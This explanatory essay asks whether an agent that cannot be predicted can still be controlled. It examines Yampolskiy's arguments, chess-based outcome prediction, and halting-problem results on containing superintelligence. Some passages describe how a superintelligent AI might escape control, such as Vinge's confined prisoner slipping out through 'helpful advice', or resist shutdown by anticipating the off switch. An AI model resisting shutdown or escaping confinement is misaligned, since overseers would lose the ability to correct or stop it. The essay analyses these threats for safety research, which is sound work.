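# Does being unable to predict a smarter agent mean being unable to control it?

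## What is the argument, and what is the reply from ships, trains, planes and rockets?

One argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that people will be unable to control a system smarter than they are because they will be unable to predict what it will do. A common reply is that crews and engineers already routinely control machines that produce more force than any crowd of people could, such as container ships, freight trains, airliners and rockets.

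If the argument is sound, part of AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, is devoted to a problem that has no solution. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) complains that researchers assume the problem of controlling highly capable machines is solvable, although nobody has rigorously shown that it is. He argues that it cannot be fully solved.

### The argument

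In premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Nobody can predict the actions of an agent smarter than themselves.
2. To control an agent, a person must be able to predict its actions.
3. So nobody can control an agent smarter than themselves.

An agent here is a system that chooses actions to reach goals, such as a person or a chess program. Intelligence is the ability to find actions that reach goals across varied situations. A smarter agent is one that does this better than its overseer in the domain under discussion, so a chess program can be smarter than its programmer at chess and nothing else. A superintelligence would be smarter than any human in practically every domain, and no such agent exists yet.

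Power is the ability to change the world, whether by force, energy, resources, access or legal authority. It is distinct from intelligence, since a locomotive has plenty of power and no intelligence. But the two are connected, because an agent that is good at finding actions can find ones that bring it more power. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, intelligence yields power because a smarter organism can change its surroundings more effectively to suit its goals.

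"Predict" can mean two things here. Action prediction is saying in advance which steps an agent will take, while outcome prediction is saying what result those steps will bring about, without knowing the steps. The developers of a strong chess program cannot list its next twenty moves, but they can say with some confidence that it will beat them. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" the specific actions of an intelligent system, even if one knows its final goals. He gives a short proof that a superintelligence would be unpredictable in this sense, but adds that statistical forecasts better than chance remain possible. The published version of the argument's opening premise is therefore about actions, and it leaves considerable room for predicting outcomes.

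Control here means being able to bring a system to a chosen result, or keep it within chosen limits, and to correct it when it strays. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, uses a stricter meaning, in which a system is controllable if some input signal can move it through its entire range of possible states. A captain doesn't need that much control to steer a ship. The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* adds two broader senses to the engineer's, which are whether a technology serves the people it affects and whether a society that depends on a technology can still direct it. Showing that operators can control a machine would not settle either of those questions.

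### The reply

The reply has the same shape:

1. Ships, trains, planes and rockets far exceed human power.
2. People control ships, trains, planes and rockets.
3. So the fact that something exceeds human ability does not rule out human control of it.

The reply circulates in several wordings, and not all of them answer the same worry. AI Impacts' wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out a related argument whose main counterargument closely resembles this reply, though neither involves prediction. The argument is that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, that people will therefore hand most decisions over to them, and that the systems will also be able to take decisions nobody gave them, so humans will lose control of the future. The counterargument is that owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower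 people, even when the software makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will.

Other versions use the history of a technology. *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Existential Threat* compares AI with cars that develop step by step into smart cars and then autonomous ones. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) opens with past fears about recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has compared AI with turbojets.

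Both arguments are valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. But the two conclusions are compatible, since people might be able to control things more powerful than themselves but not things more intelligent than themselves. For the reply to count against the first argument, its defender has to add that whatever lets people control superior power would also let them control superior intelligence.

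The other side denies that addition. According to one passage that Yampolskiy collects from earlier writers, humans control tigers because they are smarter, not stronger, and may lose control if they stop being the smartest creatures on the planet. On this view, humans control rockets as they control tigers, by using intelligence to overcome greater power, so the example gives no reassurance about controlling something more intelligent than humans.

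Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, observes in a passage Yampolskiy also quotes that calling something impossible is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. His examples include heavier-than-air flight and travel to the Moon. But a counterexample has to be a case of the thing called impossible, as the aeroplane was when it refuted the claim that nobody could build a flying machine. A rocket cannot refute the claim that nobody can control a smarter agent, because it isn't one. A chess program that beats its programmer, and that the programmer can still switch off, comes closer, though it is smarter only at chess.

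Even if we grant the extra premise, the reply counts against the argument's conclusion without showing where the mistake is. People may be able to predict more about a smarter agent than the argument allows, or they may be able to control it without predicting its actions. The machines could support either explanation, or neither. A train runs on rails, and its driver knows roughly how far it will travel after the brakes go on. If that knowledge is why people can control trains, then trains are consistent with the premise that control requires prediction. A ship in a rough sea seems different, because the helmsman cannot foresee each wave and corrects the heading as the ship swings off it.

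Unlike a ship's engine, a superintelligent system might also resist being switched off. Alan Turing suggested, without much faith in the idea, that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which quotes him, objects that a superintelligent system would already have thought of the switch and taken steps to protect itself. It argues that the system would do this to achieve its goal, even without any wish to stay alive. The objection assumes that the agent is very capable and has a reason to resist, and unpredictability alone implies neither.

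### Four ways to stop a car

Whether the argument succeeds also depends on the kind of control people hope to keep. Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, the car stops immediately when told to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom and pulls over at the first rest stop. Under delegated control, the car stops at the gym without an order from the passenger, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

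The argument is weakest against explicit control. The passenger has dictated the action, so the car's superior ability to find plans adds no uncertainty about what comes next, though the car might still disobey. Yampolskiy also attacks explicit control with a paradox, in which a passenger orders the car to "Disobey!" If the car obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order, so either way it is out of control. This shows that no machine can comply with every order a person might give. It is weak evidence about stopping cars, because a passenger can stop a car without being able to give it contradictory orders. The more practical problem, illustrated by his example of a stationary car in fast traffic, is that a person who dictates every action gets no benefit from the machine's better judgement.

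Under implicit control, the passenger no longer predicts the car's actions but can still predict that it will soon stop somewhere safe, without needing to know where. The premise that control requires predicting actions looks false here, or at least far too strong. Aligned control is harder to defend because the car acts on its own model of what the passenger wants. A passenger who cannot follow its reasoning may not be able to tell a good guess from a bad one, or from a pretext. If the car is much smarter than the passenger, its unpredictability seriously weakens this kind of control.

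Under delegated control, the argument's conclusion that the human lacks control is true, but because the AI is in control, as Yampolskiy himself says, and not because the human can't predict it. A passenger who foresaw every detail of the trip to the gym would have no more say over it than one who was taken by surprise.

He claims that none of the four kinds of control gives people both safety and control with complete certainty, which is a narrower claim than "nobody can control a smarter agent". Implicit and aligned control trade safety against control, and he accepts that a system that balances the two could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. But he rejects partial safety where human extinction is at stake. Much of the disagreement between his argument and the machine reply is about this standard, since people describe ships and planes as under control even though some sink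 or crash. Whether the same tolerance should apply to a smarter agent depends on how bad the worst failure would be, and neither argument has a premise about that.

### Where the argument comes from

Early writers on the subject reached similar worries through different arguments, and most did not assume that control requires predicting actions.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), disputed a version of the machine reply in a 1959 lecture, published in *Science* as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He rejected the common belief that a machine must remain under human control because people made it. The novelist Samuel Butler had warned in the nineteenth century that machines might come to dominate mankind. Wiener replied to those who laughed at Butler that the machines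 of Butler's day were less hazardous because they "involved only power", whereas newer ones could think and communicate to some degree, so the old assumptions no longer applied.

Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. The word "completely" is important because the programmer could still end the game, even though he no longer controlled the program's moves.

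Wiener's deeper worry was that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but too late to act, just as a driver who reacts slowly hits the wall before the brakes can help. He wrote that human action is feedback action, in which people measure what has happened and adjust what they do next. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. On this account, an operator needs timely information about what the machine is doing and the strength to act on it. That is less demanding than predicting its every step, but a machine could still be too fast for the operator to keep up. Wiener had a separate doubt about obedience. He thought people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go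 together.

The mathematician I. J. Good, a collaborator of Turing's, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever (Good 1966). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never have to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Gizmodo notes that people who quote the passage often drop this condition, and that Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. For Good, people might keep control without foreseeing much, as long as the machine helps them. He made docility a condition but did not show how to achieve it.

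*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, describes how writers who tried to extrapolate technology felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge thought that once superhuman intelligence arrived, people would have to discard their models, and change would run "beyond any hope of control". His detailed case against control, however, concerns confinement. He imagines a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. The escape depends partly on unpredictability, since the masters fail to see which piece of advice is the trick, but mostly on the difference in speed. His argument about building rules into the machine's mind concerns human competition. He expected that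 rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unfettered rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

Yampolskiy links prediction to control by arguing, citing the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, that successful control requires a model of the thing controlled. He adds that people cannot model a superintelligence. One of the writers he quotes says that people would not understand superintelligences, which are smarter by definition, and "therefore could not control them." But in his paper on unpredictability a year earlier, Yampolskiy concluded more modestly that unpredictability makes perfectly safe AI impossible, but that people can still aim for safer AI because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

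The opposing opinions he gathers include one from the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. They grant that control may be nearly impossible if the gap in intelligence is large and the system is trying to escape. But they point out that people design the system and so can choose its goals.

Does controlling an agent require predicting its actions, or is it enough to know where they lead and be able to correct them in time? Do the methods for controlling powerful machines still work on an agent that can make its own plans, including plans against its controller?

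## Is a smarter agent unpredictable, and in what sense?

The argument's opening premise is that nobody can predict the actions of an agent smarter than themselves. Yampolskiy supports it with a proof by contradiction, in which he assumes that the premise is false and derives something impossible from that. The proof takes him only a few sentences and uses no mathematics:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
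2. Then the person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition was false.

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in the 1990s. Anyone who could always predict its next move could play at least as well by making that move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in mathematics and AI safety, uses this example to conclude that programmers who want a superhuman chess program have to give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

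### Where the proof is weak

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability in terms of precise and consistent prediction, so in step 1 he supposes a person who correctly predicts every one of the agent's decisions. Refuting that supposition shows that any given person would get some decision wrong, but they might still get most of them right. Yampolskiy gave the journal version a more careful subtitle, *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*. How much it helps to predict most decisions depends on the domain. In chess, one unforeseen move can decide the game, so a forecaster who was right 99 times in 100 might still lose every game.

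Step 2 assumes that the prediction arrives in time to be useful. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry points out that people could in principle predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its calculations on paper. The reader admits that this would take far too long, and wonders whether Deep Blue is smarter than people or just faster. The distinction hardly matters to Deep Blue's opponent, who can't use a prediction that arrives after the game.

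The biggest gap is in step 3. A person could predict an agent's decisions by running a second copy of it and watching what the copy does, or by asking the agent, if it reports its plans honestly. The person could then match every decision without becoming any smarter, because the copy or the agent has done the thinking, so there is no contradiction. To restore the contradiction, Yampolskiy has to add that the person uses only their own mind. He may intend this, but engineers overseeing a real system would not have that restriction.

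Running a copy also has problems, though. The copy has to receive the same inputs as the original will, and we may not know those in advance. The copy is also a superintelligence, so anyone worried about the original should worry about the copy too.

Step 3 also fails in very simple domains. A superintelligence would play tic-tac-toe no better than a competent child, who already knows how to avoid losing, so Arbital limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play.

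With these repairs, the proof shows that no unaided person can predict every decision of an agent that is better than them in a complicated domain. This seems correct, but it does little more than restate what it means to be better at choosing actions. Less capable agents can be unpredictable in this way too. Yampolskiy himself quotes the observation that a program less competent than a person overall could still surprise them if it searches among options that people handle badly.

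The repaired version still allows plenty of prediction. When a chess player in check has only one legal move, a beginner can name it with certainty, however strong the player. A beginner can also give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things they call 5 per cent likely happen about 5 per cent of the time. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, so a beginner can achieve this by giving each move a 5 per cent chance. That forecast is nearly useless for guessing the next move, but someone who knows a little chess can improve on it. Yampolskiy allows for such forecasts, though he expects them to be most limited for a superintelligence in a novel domain.

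His conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible also depends on the premise that some action nobody foresaw might do harm. That premise is false for a chess program that can only output moves, but much more plausible for a system with access to the internet and a bank account.

### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and was good at winning. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how people grow less confident about a program's exact actions, but more confident about the final outcome of those actions, as the program becomes more capable. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) adds that the more a superior opponent's move surprises him, the surer he becomes that he will lose.

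*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the same point with Stockfish 17, a chess program much stronger than they are. They could not predict its moves, because that would require playing at least as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would beat them.

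The Elo system, the standard way of rating chess players, puts numbers on this. It converts a gap in ratings into an expected score per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the stronger player leads by *d* points, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

| Lead in rating points | Stronger player's expected score | What the weaker player can expect |
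|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 point in 2 games |
| 400 | 0.91 | 1 point in 11 games |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 point in 101 games |
| 2,000 | 0.99999 | 1 point in 100,001 games |

With each row down the table, the weaker player gets better at predicting the result but no better at predicting the next move. The last row is extrapolated, because checking it would take hundreds of thousands of games, but nobody doubts who would win the match.

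A person can know the result of a chess game without knowing the moves, even though the moves determine the result. The If Anyone Builds It page explains that the rules of chess fix the consequences of every move, but no player can work them all out. A stronger player knows more of these consequences, so an unexpected move from that player is evidence that the weaker player missed something in the position.

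Arbital makes this precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, an observer writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same forecast for either player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

Surprising moves from the two players also affect the observer's chances of winning differently. Suppose the observer expected move *x* and Deep Blue plays *z*. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so it rated *z* above *x*. Perhaps *x* was worse than the observer thought, but *z* was probably much better than the observer thought, so the observer's chances have dropped. If RandomBlue plays *z*, it has randomly drawn a move the observer had good reason to think poor, so the observer's chances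 have improved. RandomBlue's blunders come from the observer's ignorance, so a better forecaster would produce a stronger RandomBlue. This is a graded version of Yampolskiy's proof, in which the better someone can predict an agent, the closer they come to matching it.

Unintelligent processes can also have predictable results without predictable steps. One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* notes that an opponent who moves completely at random is unpredictable, yet will predictably lose. Another reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's companion post *Belief in Intelligence*, gives the example of pinball, where nobody can calculate the bounces but everyone knows that the ball ends up in the hole. A third reader's answer to this seems right. Someone who knew the probability of each bounce could work out from those alone that the ball would reach the bottom. The same kind of knowledge about Kasparov's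 moves would not be enough to predict that he wins, as RandomBlue shows, because one also has to know that he is trying to win.

This kind of outcome prediction depends on knowing the agent's goal. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets. If he didn't know what his friend wanted, he could predict only that they would arrive wherever the friend wanted to go. The friend's skill would then be no reassurance, and it would make things worse if the friend were a kidnapper. Knowing the goal is not reassuring either if the goal is unwelcome, as it is for the chess player who is 99.999 per cent sure of losing.

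### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy proposes to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how far an event changes an observer's beliefs. Let P(h) be the probability that the observer gives to a hypothesis *h* beforehand, and P(h|D) the probability after seeing the data D. The usual formula, summed over all the hypotheses, is

surprise = Σ P(h|D) × log₂( P(h|D) / P(h) )

Suppose an observer thinks an unknown chess player is equally likely to be a master or a beginner. The player makes a move that masters would choose 9 times in 100 in that position and beginners once in 100. The observer now assigns a probability of 0.9 to "master" and 0.1 to "beginner", so the surprise is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. Someone who already knew that the player was a master would not have changed their mind on that question, so their surprise would be zero.

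Bayesian surprise separates intelligence from noise. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, but someone who knows it is fair learns nothing about the die from seeing a six, so the Bayesian surprise is again zero. By contrast, an unexpected move by Stockfish teaches the observer something about the position.

Yampolskiy also suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the predicted agent. He gives no data for this, and chess suggests that it is at best half right. As the gap in ratings grows, the result of the game becomes less surprising. Surprise about moves may grow at first, but it must level off, because beyond some point extra intelligence in the opponent doesn't change the forecast. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says that he would make the same guess for Kasparov's next move as for an ordinary grandmaster's,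 because he is too weak a player to tell them apart.

One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* uses the term "Bayesian surprise" for a different quantity, the mismatch between an observer's forecast and the actual probabilities of what an agent will do. It is infinite if the agent might do something that the observer gave zero probability. The reader expects that to happen with a superintelligence, which would have options that people cannot conceive of.

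### Options nobody thought of

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that the program won't reach out and knock the board over. The novice can be nearly certain about this limit on the program's behaviour while having no idea what move it will make next.

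Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* distinguishes a strong form, in which people don't know all the rules of the domain and might not recognise a solution even if they were shown it beforehand, like a person in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. How far this applies depends on how rich the domain is, meaning roughly how much an agent can gain by searching further. A player can explore all of tic-tac-toe, so the game itself isn't rich, but playing it against a human might be, because the player could bribe or distract them. So a limit that holds on the board may fail once the agent can affect the people around it.

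The main evidence for strong uncontainability is historical. People in the 10th century could not have worked out the limits of 20th-century technology from what they knew about the world, even though they were biologically much the same as people in the 20th. This is a good reason to distrust any complete list of what a superintelligence could do, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that it could not do some particular thing. Yampolskiy quotes the counterargument that chemists understand their subject precisely enough to expect that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

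The physicist Michael Nielsen made a similar reply to Vinge's claim that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unknowable. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Nielsen calls it ridiculous to claim that nobody can make useful predictions about such a world. He says people can at least use the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. He is surely right, but these limits are very loose. An agent can't travel faster than light, but it could steal money or build weapons without breaking any physical law.

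The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in his objection to Vinge, which Yampolskiy also quotes. Bostrom predicts with some confidence that a superintelligence would start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he expects that economic reasoning could be used to predict some of their behaviour. He also thinks more detailed predictions might be possible, because people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what those agents value. A superintelligence would have the technology to arrange the world to suit its values, so someone who knew the values of the most influential people at the time could narrow the future down to a fairly small number of possibilities.

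This last prediction depends on the assumption that the creators succeed in passing on their values. If they do, they have already solved a large part of the control problem, so the prediction cannot be used to show that control is possible.

There is also a more technical reason to think that a process can be predictable overall even when its details are not. The only way to learn exactly what some processes will do is to run them step by step. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied such processes in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly change state according to their neighbours' states. According to the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, they found that these processes can still be predictable at a coarser scale. They built simplified automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the fine detail.

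The finding shows that being unable to predict every detail of a system doesn't mean being unable to predict anything important about it. It is harder to say how far this applies to agents, because a smarter agent chooses its detailed actions to bring about large-scale effects, and a cellular automaton does not. A simplified model is also useful only if it includes what people care about, such as whether anybody gets hurt.

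### Can anyone know what the agent is aiming at?

Predicting outcomes from an agent's goal requires finding out what the goal is, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, think is harder than the chess examples suggest. They agree that safety doesn't require predicting a system's every output, only whether its behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes, such as those in which humanity survives. Knowing the system's utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the system wants them, would be enough to predict this. But they argue that nobody can learn the function without having already made the prediction, and they go through three views of what a utility function is.

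A system's utility function might just be a summary of what the system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. Then learning whether a system wants to hurt people means learning whether it tends to hurt them, which was the original question. The utility function might instead be something the system picks up in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers think it has learned to solve labyrinths, but once it is outside with a pot of red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to like red floors. Lastly, engineers might write the utility function directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this would solve the problem, but they call it a technological fantasy for the kind of systems people train today.

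Their objection to the first view is too quick. Past behaviour is evidence about future behaviour even if a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, and Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goals from what its earlier actions brought about. As the robot example shows, such inferences fail when two different goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in a new situation. A smarter agent is likely to create new situations.

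Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also have a more general argument, which aims to show that nobody can have a certain method for telling whether a highly intelligent system is safe. They call such a method a safety-prediction algorithm. Their argument turns on deliberation, which is making up one's mind by weighing reasons:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
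2. If there were a safety-prediction algorithm for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of its own deliberation on matters that affect safety.
3. So there is no such algorithm.

They rely on the first premise being intuitively plausible and do not try to prove it. Someone may have a good idea of what they will decide, but until they have gone through the reasons, they might find one that changes their mind. An outsider with perfect knowledge of a person's brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. But the calculation would take far more work than the choice, so using it to skip the deliberation would not help the person.

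The second premise rests on three claims: that a safety-prediction algorithm would have to cover any deliberation that could lead to harm, that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that the algorithm has to be simpler than the system. The argument for the last claim is that a more complex algorithm might be intelligent too, and people would then need another algorithm to predict that one.

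The first premise is plausible for the full details of a decision but much less plausible for its general features. A programmer can write a chess program so that it discards illegal moves before comparing the rest. The programmer can then predict with certainty that the next move will be legal, and so could the program, before either has worked out what the move will be. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that the program never deliberated about legality. That is true, but it means their argument doesn't apply to safety properties that engineers can secure from outside the deliberation. It is doubtful that not hurting people could ever be such a property, because unlike the legality of a chess move, it depends on what happens in the world afterwards.

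The claim that the algorithm must be simpler than the system is also questionable. A program that checks a tic-tac-toe player by trying every possible game may do far more computation than the player, but it isn't intelligent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a predictor could be "stupid but complex", but object that nobody has shown how to build one for a generally intelligent system. They are similarly sceptical of designing an agent that cannot run its own safety algorithm or see its own source code, because they do not know how to stop a flexible learner from learning one particular thing.

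Their most important concession is that the argument does not rule out probabilistic forecasts of safety. Its first premise is false if "with certainty" becomes "with high probability", because people predict their own decisions with high confidence all the time. One of them, for example, can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it over. They reply that the stakes are too high for a forecast that is merely plausible, and that a probabilistic method should come with a provable margin of error. They think nobody has a reliable way to produce such margins for the kinds of systems likely to become generally intelligent. That claim is about current methods, and the self-prediction argument gives no reason to think better ones are impossible.

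## Do theorems about undecidable programs show that control is impossible?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their argument against certain safety predictions on an intuition about deliberation. Some theorems in computability theory, the study of which questions a computer can answer at all, seem to support a similar conclusion. These theorems apply to all programs, so if they ruled out control, they would rule it out for much more than smarter agents.

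### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and its input and always correctly determines whether the program will finish. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no such procedure exists.

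To see why, suppose that someone has written such a procedure as a program called Checker. A programmer can then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input:

1. Contrary runs Checker to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input.
2. If Checker's answer is "finishes", Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If Checker's answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

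When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if Checker answers that it will finish, and finishes if Checker answers that it will run forever. Checker is wrong either way, so it cannot be the procedure we supposed. Whether a program finishes is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the correct answer for every program. Running the program doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still running after a year might finish the next day.

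Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost everything else that programs do. Any property of a program's behaviour (which outputs it gives for which inputs) is undecidable if some programs have the property and others lack it. One example is whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's code, such as whether it is more than 100 lines long, which anyone can settle by counting.

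### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply these results to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They assume for the sake of argument that engineers have a perfectly precise definition of harm. Containing a program would then require a harm detector, which examines the program and the state of the world, and a gate that lets the program run if and only if it will harm nobody.

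The proof that no perfect harm detector can exist uses a program called HaltHarm. HaltHarm runs a given computation in isolation from the world and, if the computation finishes, does something that harms people. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when the computation finishes, so a perfect detector could be used to tell whether any computation finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

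Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and delete all the user's files if it found an exception. This program is harmless if the conjecture is true, but mathematicians have found neither a proof nor an exception. A detector that could tell whether each program like this one is harmless would settle many open problems in mathematics.

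To get from harm detectors to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and that harming people is among the things it could do. They conclude that no procedure can solve the containment problem. This step is weak, because an ordinary laptop can also run any program if it has enough memory. They also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, which is one that can carry out any computation. If that ability made something impossible to contain, it would be impossible to imprison such a person. The theorem implies nothing about which program the machine actually runs, which is what matters for containing it.

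### One program or all programs

Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides whether every program is harmful, but not one that decides it for a particular program. The question can't be undecidable for a single program. The program is either harmful or harmless, so one of two trivial procedures ("always answer yes" and "always answer no") gets it right. It can be hard to find out which, but sometimes it is easy. Yampolskiy notes that people can verify a static tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and that it is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". There are only 255,168 possible games, so a computer could also check the program by playing through all of them. Yampolskiy sets such cases aside because he is interested in the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving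 itself.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that large programs must be harder to inspect than small ones, and that some tiny ones are already too hard. Their example is the busy beaver, the simple abstract machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines of its size. When they wrote, the record for machines with five internal states was 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody had managed to prove never stop. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem is undecidable. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since it is easy to certify that a million-line program will never delete files if it has no means of deleting them.

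People can also design a whole family of programs that provably meet a standard. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given standard. They propose starting from a few components that provably meet the standard and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if every component outputs a number between 0 and 1, and people can combine components only by averaging their outputs, then all of the infinitely many programs they can build also output a number between 0 and 1, and nobody has to inspect them.

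Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs, for instance in train scheduling. They reply that this approach can't help with superintelligence, because people want superintelligence for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which need unrestricted programs that take the state of the world as input. This is a claim about what would be useful, and they don't prove it. The program's reasoning may need to be unrestricted, but it is less convincing that its outputs do. Engineers could let a program search however it likes for a vaccine and still only let it output a chemical recipe. It would be hard to determine whether the recipe is safe, but biologists could test it.

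### Answering "unknown"

The HaltHarm proof covers detectors that must answer yes or no for every program, so it does not rule out a checker that can also answer "unknown, so do not run". Such a checker approves a program only when it has a proof that the program is harmless, so it never approves a harmful one.

A gatekeeper that may abstain but never approves a harmful program must also refuse some harmless ones, as *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves. HaltHarm, which the paper reuses, shows why. Suppose a gatekeeper never approved a harmful program and eventually approved every harmless one. A person could then find out whether any computation finishes by running it while submitting the matching HaltHarm program for approval. If the computation finishes, the person sees it finish. If it never finishes, HaltHarm is harmless, so the approval eventually arrives.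 This method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such gatekeeper exists.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, derives a related limit from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. He concludes that no fixed verifier that avoids false approvals can certify every compliant case of arbitrarily high complexity. Complexity doesn't rule out every certificate, though. A program that prints one particular string of a million random digits is very complex in this sense, but it plainly deletes no files. Hasan recommends that each case come with its own proof of correctness.

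Neither result implies that a checker would refuse many programs that people need. It would refuse the Goldbach program, but a mathematician could get the search approved by leaving out the file deletion or stopping after a million numbers. Such restrictions are likely to cause more problems for an agent that has to act quickly in an unfamiliar situation. Refusing to run an agent can also be unsafe, for example if it controls a patient's ventilator.

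### Programs that always stop

If HaltHarm may run for only a million steps, a detector can simulate those steps and check whether the program reaches the harmful instruction. Melo and colleagues want engineers to build AI systems that always stop, and time limits like this are central to their proposal. A standard neural network already stops, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. A language model runs such a network repeatedly, adding a piece of text each time, until it produces a marker that ends the text. That marker might never come, so developers also set a maximum length. An agent program that calls the model repeatedly could still run forever, so it needs its own limit.

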